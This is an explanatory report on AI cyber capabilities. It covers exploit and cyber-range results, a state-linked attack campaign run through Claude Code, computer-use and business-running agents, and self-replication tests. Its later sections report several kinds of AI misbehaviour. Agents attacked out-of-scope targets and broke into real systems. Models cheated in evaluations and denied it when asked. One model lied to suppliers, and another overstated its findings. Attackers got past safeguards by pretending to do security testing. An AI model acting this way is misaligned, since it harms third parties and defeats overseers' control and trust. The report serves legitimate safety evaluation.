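Raw crash counts can overstate how many vulnerabilities a model has found. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 search 431 open-source projects, it produced 56 crashes, but manual checks confirmed only 22 distinct zero-days, or 39 percent. Some of the other crashes may have been duplicates, so 39 percent is a lower limit on precision. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes, which came down to seven distinct zero-days.

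In April 2026, Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, making it the first model credited with that many. Human reviewers had checked only 198 of the reports by then. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 percent of those, which suggests that most of the checked reports were sound. This is weaker evidence about the unchecked reports, unless the reviewers picked the 198 at random.

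In August Anthropic tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 on 15 open-source projects. Johnson reports that agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities, while agents that shared information found 266, nearly 13 times as many, using about four times as many tokens. The article does not give the number that people confirmed. If only 39 percent were valid, as with GPT-5's crashes, the total would be about 100.

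### Whether attackers or defenders gain first

Developers can use the same models to find flaws in their own software. They have the source code, they can search it before release, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. The zero-days that Wang and colleagues found while running their benchmark had been in the software for at least 969 days on average, so fixing them removed flaws that attackers could have exploited for years. If software contains a limited number of serious flaws, and new code gets the same checks before release, defenders should benefit more than attackers in the long run.

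Models also could repair software flaws before they could attack well-protected software. In spring 2026, GPT-5.4 could repair 87 percent of the flaws it was shown, while publicly available models could fully exploit only one of the 41 flaws in V8. This comparison slightly overstates the defenders' advantage, because V8 is an unusually hard target and Shi and colleagues found that a few of the patches blocked the reported crash without fixing the underlying mistake.

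This early advantage did not last long. By July the leading US models were exploiting about half of the V8 flaws. Developers have tried to preserve the advantage by restricting access. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations to secure their own software, and OpenAI has similarly limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. Such a head start lasts only until another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent misuse. Access to source code may also matter less than it did. In XBOW's tests, GPT-5.5 without the code did better than an earlier version with it.

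Slow repair is the main weakness in the defenders' case, because a flaw stays open until someone fixes it and users install the fix. When Wang and colleagues' paper appeared, maintainers had patched only ten of the 34 zero-days the team had reported. In April 2026, more than 99 percent of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. Defenders seem to have gained before attackers in finding flaws, but not yet in fixing them, and an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaws before they are patched. None of these tests measures how many attacks AI has caused or prevented, so they cannot show whether attackers or defenders have gained more overall.

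### OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. It also placed GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, at that level. A model reaches Critical if it meets the zero-day condition described earlier or if, given only a general goal, it devises and carries out a new kind of attack from beginning to end against well-protected targets.

In September OpenAI went beyond its August precaution and concluded that Astra meets the threshold. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen material about the flaws during training, so it built a similar test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public more recently. On this test, Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.

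During that test, Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit. This is better evidence than the perfect score, because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported. Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them so that opening a file was enough to run commands on the computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full administrator rights.

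These results mostly support the zero-day condition but do not prove every part of it. The condition refers to "many" critical systems, but OpenAI's announcement describes successes against a browser engine, a browser and an operating system. The condition also requires the model to work without human intervention, but experts led the final assessments and the announcement does not explain how much they contributed. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats its test results as a lower bound. Given the harm a false negative could do, OpenAI had good reason to accept evidence that fell somewhat short of the condition.

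The rating describes what Astra can do with the access OpenAI gives approved defenders, while ordinary users get a more restricted version. The rating is also of little use for comparing companies, because Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Mythos Preview therefore has no equivalent rating, although it had exploited 18 of the V8 flaws months earlier.

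## Attacks on whole simulated networks

A working exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program or computer. Someone who wants a company's research data normally also has to explore the network, obtain passwords and move between machines until they reach the one that holds the data. Exploit tests such as ExploitBench don't cover these later steps. Testers measure them on a cyber range, a simulated network that an agent can attack without touching real systems.

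### Why long attacks are harder

Small error rates compound over a long attack. A hypothetical agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake would finish a 32-step attack in 0.95^32, or about 19 percent, of its attempts. If it noticed every mistake and could retry the step once, with the same chance of success, it would complete each step 99.75 percent of the time and the whole attack about 92 percent of the time. An agent that can recover from errors may therefore do much better than its skill at single steps suggests.

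Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, observed that models often did well on individual tasks but failed when they had to put the tasks in order, follow a plan with branches or fix their own errors. It created *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark of simulated attack scenarios, in response.

### How testers build and score a range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) first relied on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a server to find a hidden string of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the institute moved on from them. The challenges are easy to grade, but most consist of a few Linux machines that can all reach one another, so an agent can quickly survey the whole network. They rarely include monitoring software or false leads, and they leave out the work of exploring a network because human players would find it boring.

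AISI builds each range by running many virtual machines (simulated computers) on powerful physical servers. This lets the designers include Windows computers and separate parts of the network with firewalls. They also scatter information, so a document on one machine may reveal how another part of the network is organised. Ghanem suspected that good ranges are scarce partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

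Testers can measure the share of runs in which an agent reaches the final goal, or the average number of steps it completes along a route the range's designers planned. The average separates weaker models from stronger ones even when none can finish. However, it counts easy and hard steps equally, so a model that completes half the steps may have done far less than half the work.

It can also be hard to tell why an agent stopped. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that an agent may stall because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. Testers have to read the record of the run to find out which.

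### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, divided into four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

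Most of Mythos Preview's lead in average steps came from its three complete runs. Its ten runs averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the three complete runs account for 96 of those. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. The completion rate matters most if the attacker needs control of the whole network, but one who only wants some of the data might get it in far fewer steps.

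AISI soon tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a range that includes industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Testers need to record the exact version they tested, since versions with the same name may differ in ability.

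These results show that a model could take over a small, poorly protected network once it had access. The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alert carried no penalty.

### Computing budget

An agent's score also depends on how many tokens testers let it use. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the range with a limit below 30 million tokens.

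The same effect appears on AISI's shorter cyber tasks. Its paper *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8 percent of the tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so a low limit can also hide progress between generations.

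A determined attacker can afford larger token budgets. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost around $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. A full 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5.

Irregular proposed using cost per success to choose a budget. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If ten attempts cost $100 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $500. It tends to be high at small budgets, because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra money goes mainly to agents that have already made a mistake they can't recover from. The lowest point is a good guide to what an attack would cost, but a tester who wants to rule out a capability should use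 a larger budget, because some attackers would.

### How fast the length of cyber tasks is growing

AISI also tracks a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long a human expert would need. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. It based these estimates on its shorter tasks because it had only two ranges at the time.

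In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate estimate by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, based on tests with ten security professionals. The last column below shows how much the horizon would grow in a year at each rate.

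| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, for the period since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's software tasks since late 2024, as calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

It is reassuring that the recent estimates agree, since they come from different tasks and partly different models. AISI's figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

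The tests had also become too easy to be conclusive. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. For most tasks, the human times were experts' estimates rather than measurements.

AISI based these trends on a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. With a limit of 50 million, the horizon of the leading models rose from roughly two hours to 14, and the trend over the past year became about 60 percent steeper. That increase would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. A quoted doubling time should therefore include the token limit and the required success rate.

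### Zero Energy

AISI built a harder range, "Zero Energy", to find out whether models could break into a well-protected network where nobody had deliberately left a way through. The range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the security design.

The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems have separate account systems, and its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators. The agent's goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and it received no hints or login details. To succeed, it had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password.

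AISI published the results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* on December 1, 2026. The figures below are from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
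| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The five hours in Constantin's headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long.

That median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have stopped at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs before they succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs rule out mere luck, but a model with a true success rate of about 78 percent could also produce that result.

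Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Success rates on Zero Energy no longer distinguish the best models, but speed and cost still do. GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of its predecessor's time.

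### Which way the caveats point

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the success rates overstate what an ordinary user could do with the public versions, but not the models' ability.

The models also benefited from the lack of a security team to watch for intruders and respond to them, although the network's computers had automatic protection. The median attack took 15 hours, which might give a real company's security team time to notice it and disconnect the affected machines. Astra may be weaker at avoiding detection than at breaking in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 100 percent on simulated network attacks but only 52 percent on evasion, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent.

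AISI also turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that guards stored login details, because they worked badly inside the simulation. The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Both made the attack easier than it would have been on a fully protected network, though many real organisations are slow to install updates too.

The unintended head start is a more serious problem for measuring attacks from outside the network. A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as a position of "assumed compromise". The results therefore overstate the models' demonstrated ability to attack from outside.

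They remain relevant to an attacker who has already got into the network. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model that saved time and money by building on an earlier model's break-in, so real agents may sometimes have a head start as well. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version of the range.

The network's size and design affect the result too, but the direction of the bias is less clear. A small network has fewer places to search, which helps the agent. But the simulated network had no real users to make mistakes and none of the forgotten old systems that attackers often exploit, which makes it harder to attack than many real networks. The NCSC thought it might be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

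Zero Energy also had no cloud services, which most organisations now use to manage accounts and security. These services could give an agent new ways to break in or give defenders better tools, so results from the range provide little evidence about networks that depend on them.

The result is somewhat less alarming than it looks, because the goal was narrow. Recovering an administrator's password data is an important step, but an attacker would still have to use the data to steal information or cause damage, and might be caught doing so.

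Other conditions held the models back. They had no internet access or human help, and AISI believes that better supporting software or a larger budget could improve their results. The Jakarta Post quotes the institute's view that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' ability on this network, but they might do worse against a network with a security team and every protection switched on.

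Irregular was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra, which did not succeed against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests. The evaluators may have meant different things by "hardened", since Zero Energy had some of its protections disabled. The NCSC thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, but it did not treat the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

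### The GTG-1002 campaign

A real campaign from 2025 shows how range scores can understate the danger from weaker models. That November, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them.

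Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the practical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported obtaining login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

No model completed The Last Ones until April 2026, seven months after Anthropic detected the campaign. The attackers probably succeeded with a weaker model partly because they could correct its mistakes where an unaided agent would have stalled. AISI did not measure this kind of help on Zero Energy.

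The attackers also had many targets and did not need to succeed against all of them. An agent with a 10 percent chance of breaking into each of 30 targets would break into three on average. On a range, the same agent would fail nine times out of ten and might look harmless.

In other ways the campaign was harder than an attack on a range. The attackers had to get around Claude's safeguards, which they did partly by pretending to do legitimate security testing. They also risked detection, and Anthropic eventually noticed the activity, banned the accounts and warned the affected organisations. A test with safeguards off leaves out both obstacles.

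The estimate of 80 to 90 percent is Anthropic's own, and outside security researchers questioned it because the company published few technical details that they could check. It also does not measure uplift, since a state-sponsored group might have broken into the same organisations without AI. The campaign is best read as evidence that partial autonomy was useful to real attackers before any model could complete a range alone.

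## Acting on real or virtual events through software tools

The skills that let an agent take over a simulated network are also useful for ordinary work, such as paying invoices or ordering supplies. The reporting clause's least clear item, "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events", probably covered such work. The phrase has two plausible readings, which require different tests.

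### What the phrase probably means

The item could refer to tool use, where a model changes things by operating software or machines, such as by deleting a database or opening a valve. It could also refer to persuasion, where a model changes what people believe or do, for example by helping someone run thousands of fake accounts before an election.

The wording fits tool use better than persuasion. It specifies "software or tools", and a persuasive message needs neither. It also echoes the order's definition of AI, printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which mentions "decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That definition applies to AI of every kind, so the order evidently does not use "influence" only for persuasion. The drafters also warned of "disinformation" in the order's first section but left the word out of this clause. The matching item in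 the White House's 2023 commitments supports this reading too, because it refers to "tool use".

The word "events" is the best argument for the persuasion reading, because it suits an election or a riot better than a change to a file. The phrase also leaves open whether the model or a person uses the software. The definition of AI also includes "recommendations", which take effect only when somebody follows them.

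Tool use is the more likely meaning, but the order is ambiguous, and a careful company would have reported tests of both. An agent can also combine the two, for instance by creating online accounts and using them to mislead people.

### Why acting through tools is a concern

An agent's mistake can take effect at once, whereas a person has to act on a chatbot's bad advice and may notice the mistake first. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports examples from a test of office and professional work. One agent uploaded a software project as instructed, but the files included a secret access key. Another downloaded 372 megabytes of audio to a computer with about 398 megabytes of free space, and the disk filled up.

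Even rare mistakes add up over long tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 used an average of 318 tool calls per task in that test. If each call had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of doing damage, about 27 percent of tasks of that length would include at least one damaging call.

Misuse also gets easier when it requires fewer people. Someone who wants to empty a company's accounts or shut down its machinery may need employees to carry out the orders, and they can refuse or report him. An agent with the right access could carry out the orders instead.

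Some effects are also hard to undo. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it cannot make people forget a published secret and may never recover a payment. Actions that affect physical equipment can injure people.

Owners can reduce these dangers by limiting what an agent can access and requiring approval for payments or deletions. Approval works if somebody reads the requests, but a person who has to approve hundreds of steps loses most of the time the agent was supposed to save and is likely to start approving them without looking.

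### A definition that can be tested

A workable definition of this capability is being able to change systems outside the agent's own conversation to pursue a goal, without a person approving each step. It has four parts that testers can measure. The results in the last column are invented.

| Part | What to measure | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Which systems the agent can change, and how reliably | Corrects a customer record in 19 of 20 attempts |
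| Task length | The longest task, in skilled human time, that it completes at a set success rate | Completes half of all two-hour tasks |
| Effect | The largest loss, and how much remains after someone tries to undo it | Pays out $5,000 by mistake, of which $4,000 is recoverable |
| Scope | The share of runs with any action outside the instructions | 3 of 1,000 runs |

Reach, task length and effect describe an agent's capability, while scope describes its propensity. Testers should not average the four into one score. An agent that books meeting rooms perfectly has a higher success rate than one that gets one in ten pension payments wrong, but it is less dangerous.

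An agent's reach also depends on the access testers grant it, so a report should list the accounts, permissions and spending limits the agent had. If an agent fails to make a payment because it has no bank account, the test does not show that it lacks the skill.

### Operating a computer

OSWorld 2.0 is the most demanding of the widely used tests of computer use. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as those in the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's rules, finding receipts in an email account, checking them against bank records, and entering the claim in an old web portal. A new email may change the task while the agent is working, and if some of the evidence is missing, the agent should ask the user.

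The designers built their own copies of 31 online services, so that agents could work with realistic email and banking without touching real accounts. They check the final state of the computer against an average of about 27 conditions per task. This gives two scores. If s is the share of the available credit that an agent earns on a task, and there are N tasks, then:

partial credit = 100 × (sum of all s) / N

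full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

An agent that scored 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on four tasks would average 70 percent partial credit but fully complete only 25 percent of the tasks. The results from June 2026 show a similar gap. The last column gives the cost of each task divided by the share that the model completed.

| Model | Full completion | Partial credit | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
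|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | $196 |

GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Opus 4.7 but finished fewer tasks. Task length was a major obstacle. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but no model in *OSWorld 2.0*'s comparison by task length completed any that take more than 163 minutes. The agents usually managed the individual clicks and commands but failed because they lost track of a requirement, missed new information or did not check their work.

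Newer models score much higher, but many published figures are for partial credit. In September, OpenAI reported 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task, and 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 75 minutes. According to a leaderboard kept by Steel, Astra's result covers only the tasks that can run offline. The same leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 as fully completing 31.4 percent of tasks in an independent run by the company Snorkel, while Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* gives the model 70.6 percent partial credit. The two figures come from different runs, but they suggest that a model can earn about 70 percent of the credit and still finish fewer than a third of the tasks.

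Small differences between the leading models mean little. The offline subset has 82 tasks, and *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper that used it, scored one as zero because the task's setup failed. Each task is worth up to 1.2 points, so Astra's two-point lead over Opus 5 is worth less than two tasks. Google reported the best of three runs for Gemini 4 Argon, which makes its 69.2 percent harder to compare. Yutori lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.7 percent, three points below OpenAI's figure for the same model.

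The appropriate score depends on the harm. An agent that stops before submitting a loan application is useless to a fraudster, so full completion is the better measure for fraud. Neither score is adequate for accidents, because an agent could publish a password while doing the task and still earn full credit. Testers need separate checks for side effects, and *OSWorld 2.0* has them for only some of its tasks.

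### Running a business

Office tasks end after a few hours, but an agent running a business has to keep track of its plans and accounts for months. The AI company Andon Labs designed Vending-Bench, released in February 2025, to measure this ability. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. Each decision is easy, so a failure usually means that the agent has lost track of what it was doing.

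Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of about $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. In one failed run, an agent treated the daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. The worst run may matter more to a business owner than the average, and five runs are too few to show how bad the results could be.

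A harder version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ended with an average balance of about $8,018. Andon Labs also found that it lied to suppliers and promised customers refunds that it did not pay. Anyone judging the model by profit alone would have mistaken this conduct for good management. However, its instructions had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it may have recognised that the business was a simulation.

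In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025, while people stocked the shelves. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800, partly because Claude sold metal cubes below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. With newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money later that year, but customers could still persuade the AI to make mistakes. For example, it was ready to agree on a fixed price for a future delivery of onions until someone pointed out that US law forbids this.

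The real shop tested the agent against people who enjoyed tricking it, whom the simulation mostly left out. But it was a single business with friendly staff nearby, so the results are weak evidence of how often an agent would lose money elsewhere. The shop could lose only small amounts, but the same weakness would be far more serious in an agent that approved loans.

### Robots and laboratory equipment

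Moving around a building, one of several abilities involved in controlling physical systems, is still hard for general-purpose models, at least judging by tests from 2025. In Butter-Bench, another test by Andon Labs, models directed a robot vacuum cleaner through household errands such as finding and delivering a packet of butter. The best model completed 40 percent of the tasks, while people averaged 95 percent. Newer models would probably do better, but the result is consistent with the weakness in spatial tasks seen in computer-use tests.

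A model can also help people control a robot. In Anthropic's Project Fetch, two teams of employees without robotics experience programmed a robot dog. The team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks, and the team without it finished six. On the tasks both teams completed, the Claude team took about half as long. This is uplift in the sense used for biology, though with only two teams it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the AI.

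Laboratories are easier for a model to control because their machines already take instructions from software. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University showed that a system built on GPT-4 could plan standard chemical reactions and carry them out with laboratory robots. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a much larger project in which GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory. After more than 36,000 reactions, the project cut the cost of making a test protein by 40 percent. People still prepared materials and supervised the equipment.

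What an agent can do physically therefore depends heavily on which machines people have connected to computers. A model with poor spatial skills could do little with a household robot but a great deal with a factory whose control system accepts typed commands. Testers should measure separately how well the agent controls each kind of equipment, and record whether it could override the equipment's safety limits.

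### Whether an agent stays within its instructions

None of these capability tests measures how often an agent would act outside its instructions. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate routes to severe cyber harm.

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested whether models in a simulated cybersecurity exercise would attack somebody outside it, in particular through a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the intended target uses. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The models were given a defined list of targets. Earlier attempts at the exercise had failed, and the agent appeared to have internet access that the organisers had left on by accident.

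A language model wrote 100 scenarios, and the researchers ran each one five times. A second model simulated the result of every command, so nothing reached a real system. AISI switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks. It found no sign that the instructions encouraged the behaviour.

Astra carried out a complete attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The attacks included fake identities and misleading messages to the software's maintainers, so Astra was influencing people as well as operating tools. The rates may be too low because some runs timed out at an earlier stage. GPT-5.5's result is less certain because AISI tested it on fewer scenarios.

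Clearer instructions made Astra much less likely to go out of bounds. On the ten scenarios that had most often led it to do so in early tests, it made a complete attack in 26 of 50 runs. After AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it made a complete attack in four of 49 runs (8 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 2 to 20 percent). That rate is still far too high for an agent with access to the real internet.

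Astra also asked for permission at least once in 82 percent of runs on those ten scenarios. The only reply it received was an automatic message to continue using its best judgement, and in 44 percent of runs it treated this as approval. A company could easily create the same problem in its own harness by having software answer questions that a person should answer.

The main objection is that Astra may have attacked because it recognised the simulation. It sometimes pointed out errors in the simulated environment and used them to justify an attack. But it also reported errors that did not exist, and it attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Souly and colleagues could not determine how much of the difference between models came from recognising the simulation. They still considered the behaviour concerning because the targets were outside the exercise, whether or not they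 were real.

Choosing ten scenarios on the basis of Astra's own behaviour probably had little effect on its overall rate. If the 29.2 percent figure covers all 100 scenarios, leaving out those ten would lower it only to about 27 percent.

OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. The test, based on the Hugging Face incident, gives agents difficult or impossible tasks. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48 percent of cases and Astra in none. The rankings may differ because OpenAI had corrected the behaviour it knew about from the incident, but not the behaviour that AISI's scenarios drew out. This is only a guess, since the tests also differed in their tasks and in what counted as a violation. Either way, one good result can't establish that a model generally follows its instructions.

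The rate also depends on which tasks testers set and what behavior they count. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was about one flag per 1,600 tasks, because most coding tasks give an agent little reason to break the rules. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted some form of cheating in 12.6 percent of tests in UK AISI's regular cyber evaluations. UK AISI counts any out-of-scope or forbidden shortcut as cheating, a much broader category than supply-chain attacks. Every model it examined for cheating attempted it, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

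Testers can connect these figures by estimating how often the risky situation arises. If one task in 10,000 resembled AISI's scenarios, a million tasks would include 100 of them. At the simulated rates, Astra would make about 29 attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol about six. Nobody has published a good estimate of the real frequency, and active safeguards should stop many of the attempts.

### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

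AI agents acted against real organisations in 2026. The best-known case is the July break-in at Hugging Face. METR investigated it and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part, apparently to learn how their evaluation scored them. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

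In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Help Net Security reported that the agent accessed public and non-public files. AISI also found unauthorised actions in its own tests. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 of them. Souly and colleagues cite a press report of a similar case involving Meta.

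People may also use agents to harm others. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions an "AI-powered hack" that disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. The article does not explain how much of the work the AI did, so the case is weak evidence about agents, but it shows the kind of harm that the effect part of the definition should cover.

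These cases show that agents can reach real systems without anyone asking them to. Nobody knows how many comparable runs ended without trouble, so we can't calculate how often this happens. Many of the cases happened in cybersecurity tests, where the agents had been told to attack something, as an office assistant rarely would be. But there may be other cases, because outsiders learned of most of these only when a developer or victim disclosed them.

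### Self-replication

Self-replication, the last item in the reporting clause, is a special case of tool use. It should have its own test because the copies could keep running after the operator shuts down the original.

Nobody should release a model to test whether it can replicate itself, so evaluators divide the task into component abilities. The model needs money or computing power, a copy of its own weights, a way to install and run them, and a way to keep the copy running. Some developers publish their models' weights, which makes getting a copy trivial. An agent could also copy only its harness and continue to use the developer's servers, but the developer could then cut it off.

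UK AISI published RepliBench, its benchmark for these components, in April 2025. It contains 65 tasks in 20 groups, all run in controlled environments. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50 percent chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, but in only nine on the hardest version of each. With ten attempts, a model that succeeds only 7 percent of the time would pass that mark. Models did well at renting computers from cloud providers and poorly at passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

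AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models' success rate on its self-replication tasks had risen from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that the institute saw these abilities only in tightly controlled experiments and that no model tried to replicate spontaneously.

A model that scores 60 percent on the four component abilities needed to replicate itself may complete the whole chain much less often. If it had a 60 percent chance at each component and could not retry, it would succeed about 13 percent of the time. With retries it might do much better, unless one step, such as an identity check, stopped it every time. Testers should therefore report the weakest component as well as the average, and try the complete chain in a sealed environment.

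Whether copies spread also depends on how quickly people find them and shut them down. If each copy made an average of 1.2 more before somebody shut it down, the twentieth generation would contain about 38 copies. At an average of 0.8, the expected number would be about 0.01, and the copies would almost certainly have died out. RepliBench does not measure how quickly people would shut copies down, which depends on cloud companies and security teams as much as on the model.

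## Influencing people through persuasion and manipulation

An agent can change events by talking to people as well as by operating software. The second reading of "influence" in the reporting clause concerns the ability to change what people believe, how they vote, what they buy or what they say in public. Trials of this ability are much larger than those in biology, but most measure the effects of conversations lasting about ten minutes, while the feared harm usually involves a campaign lasting months.

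### Persuasion, manipulation and campaigns

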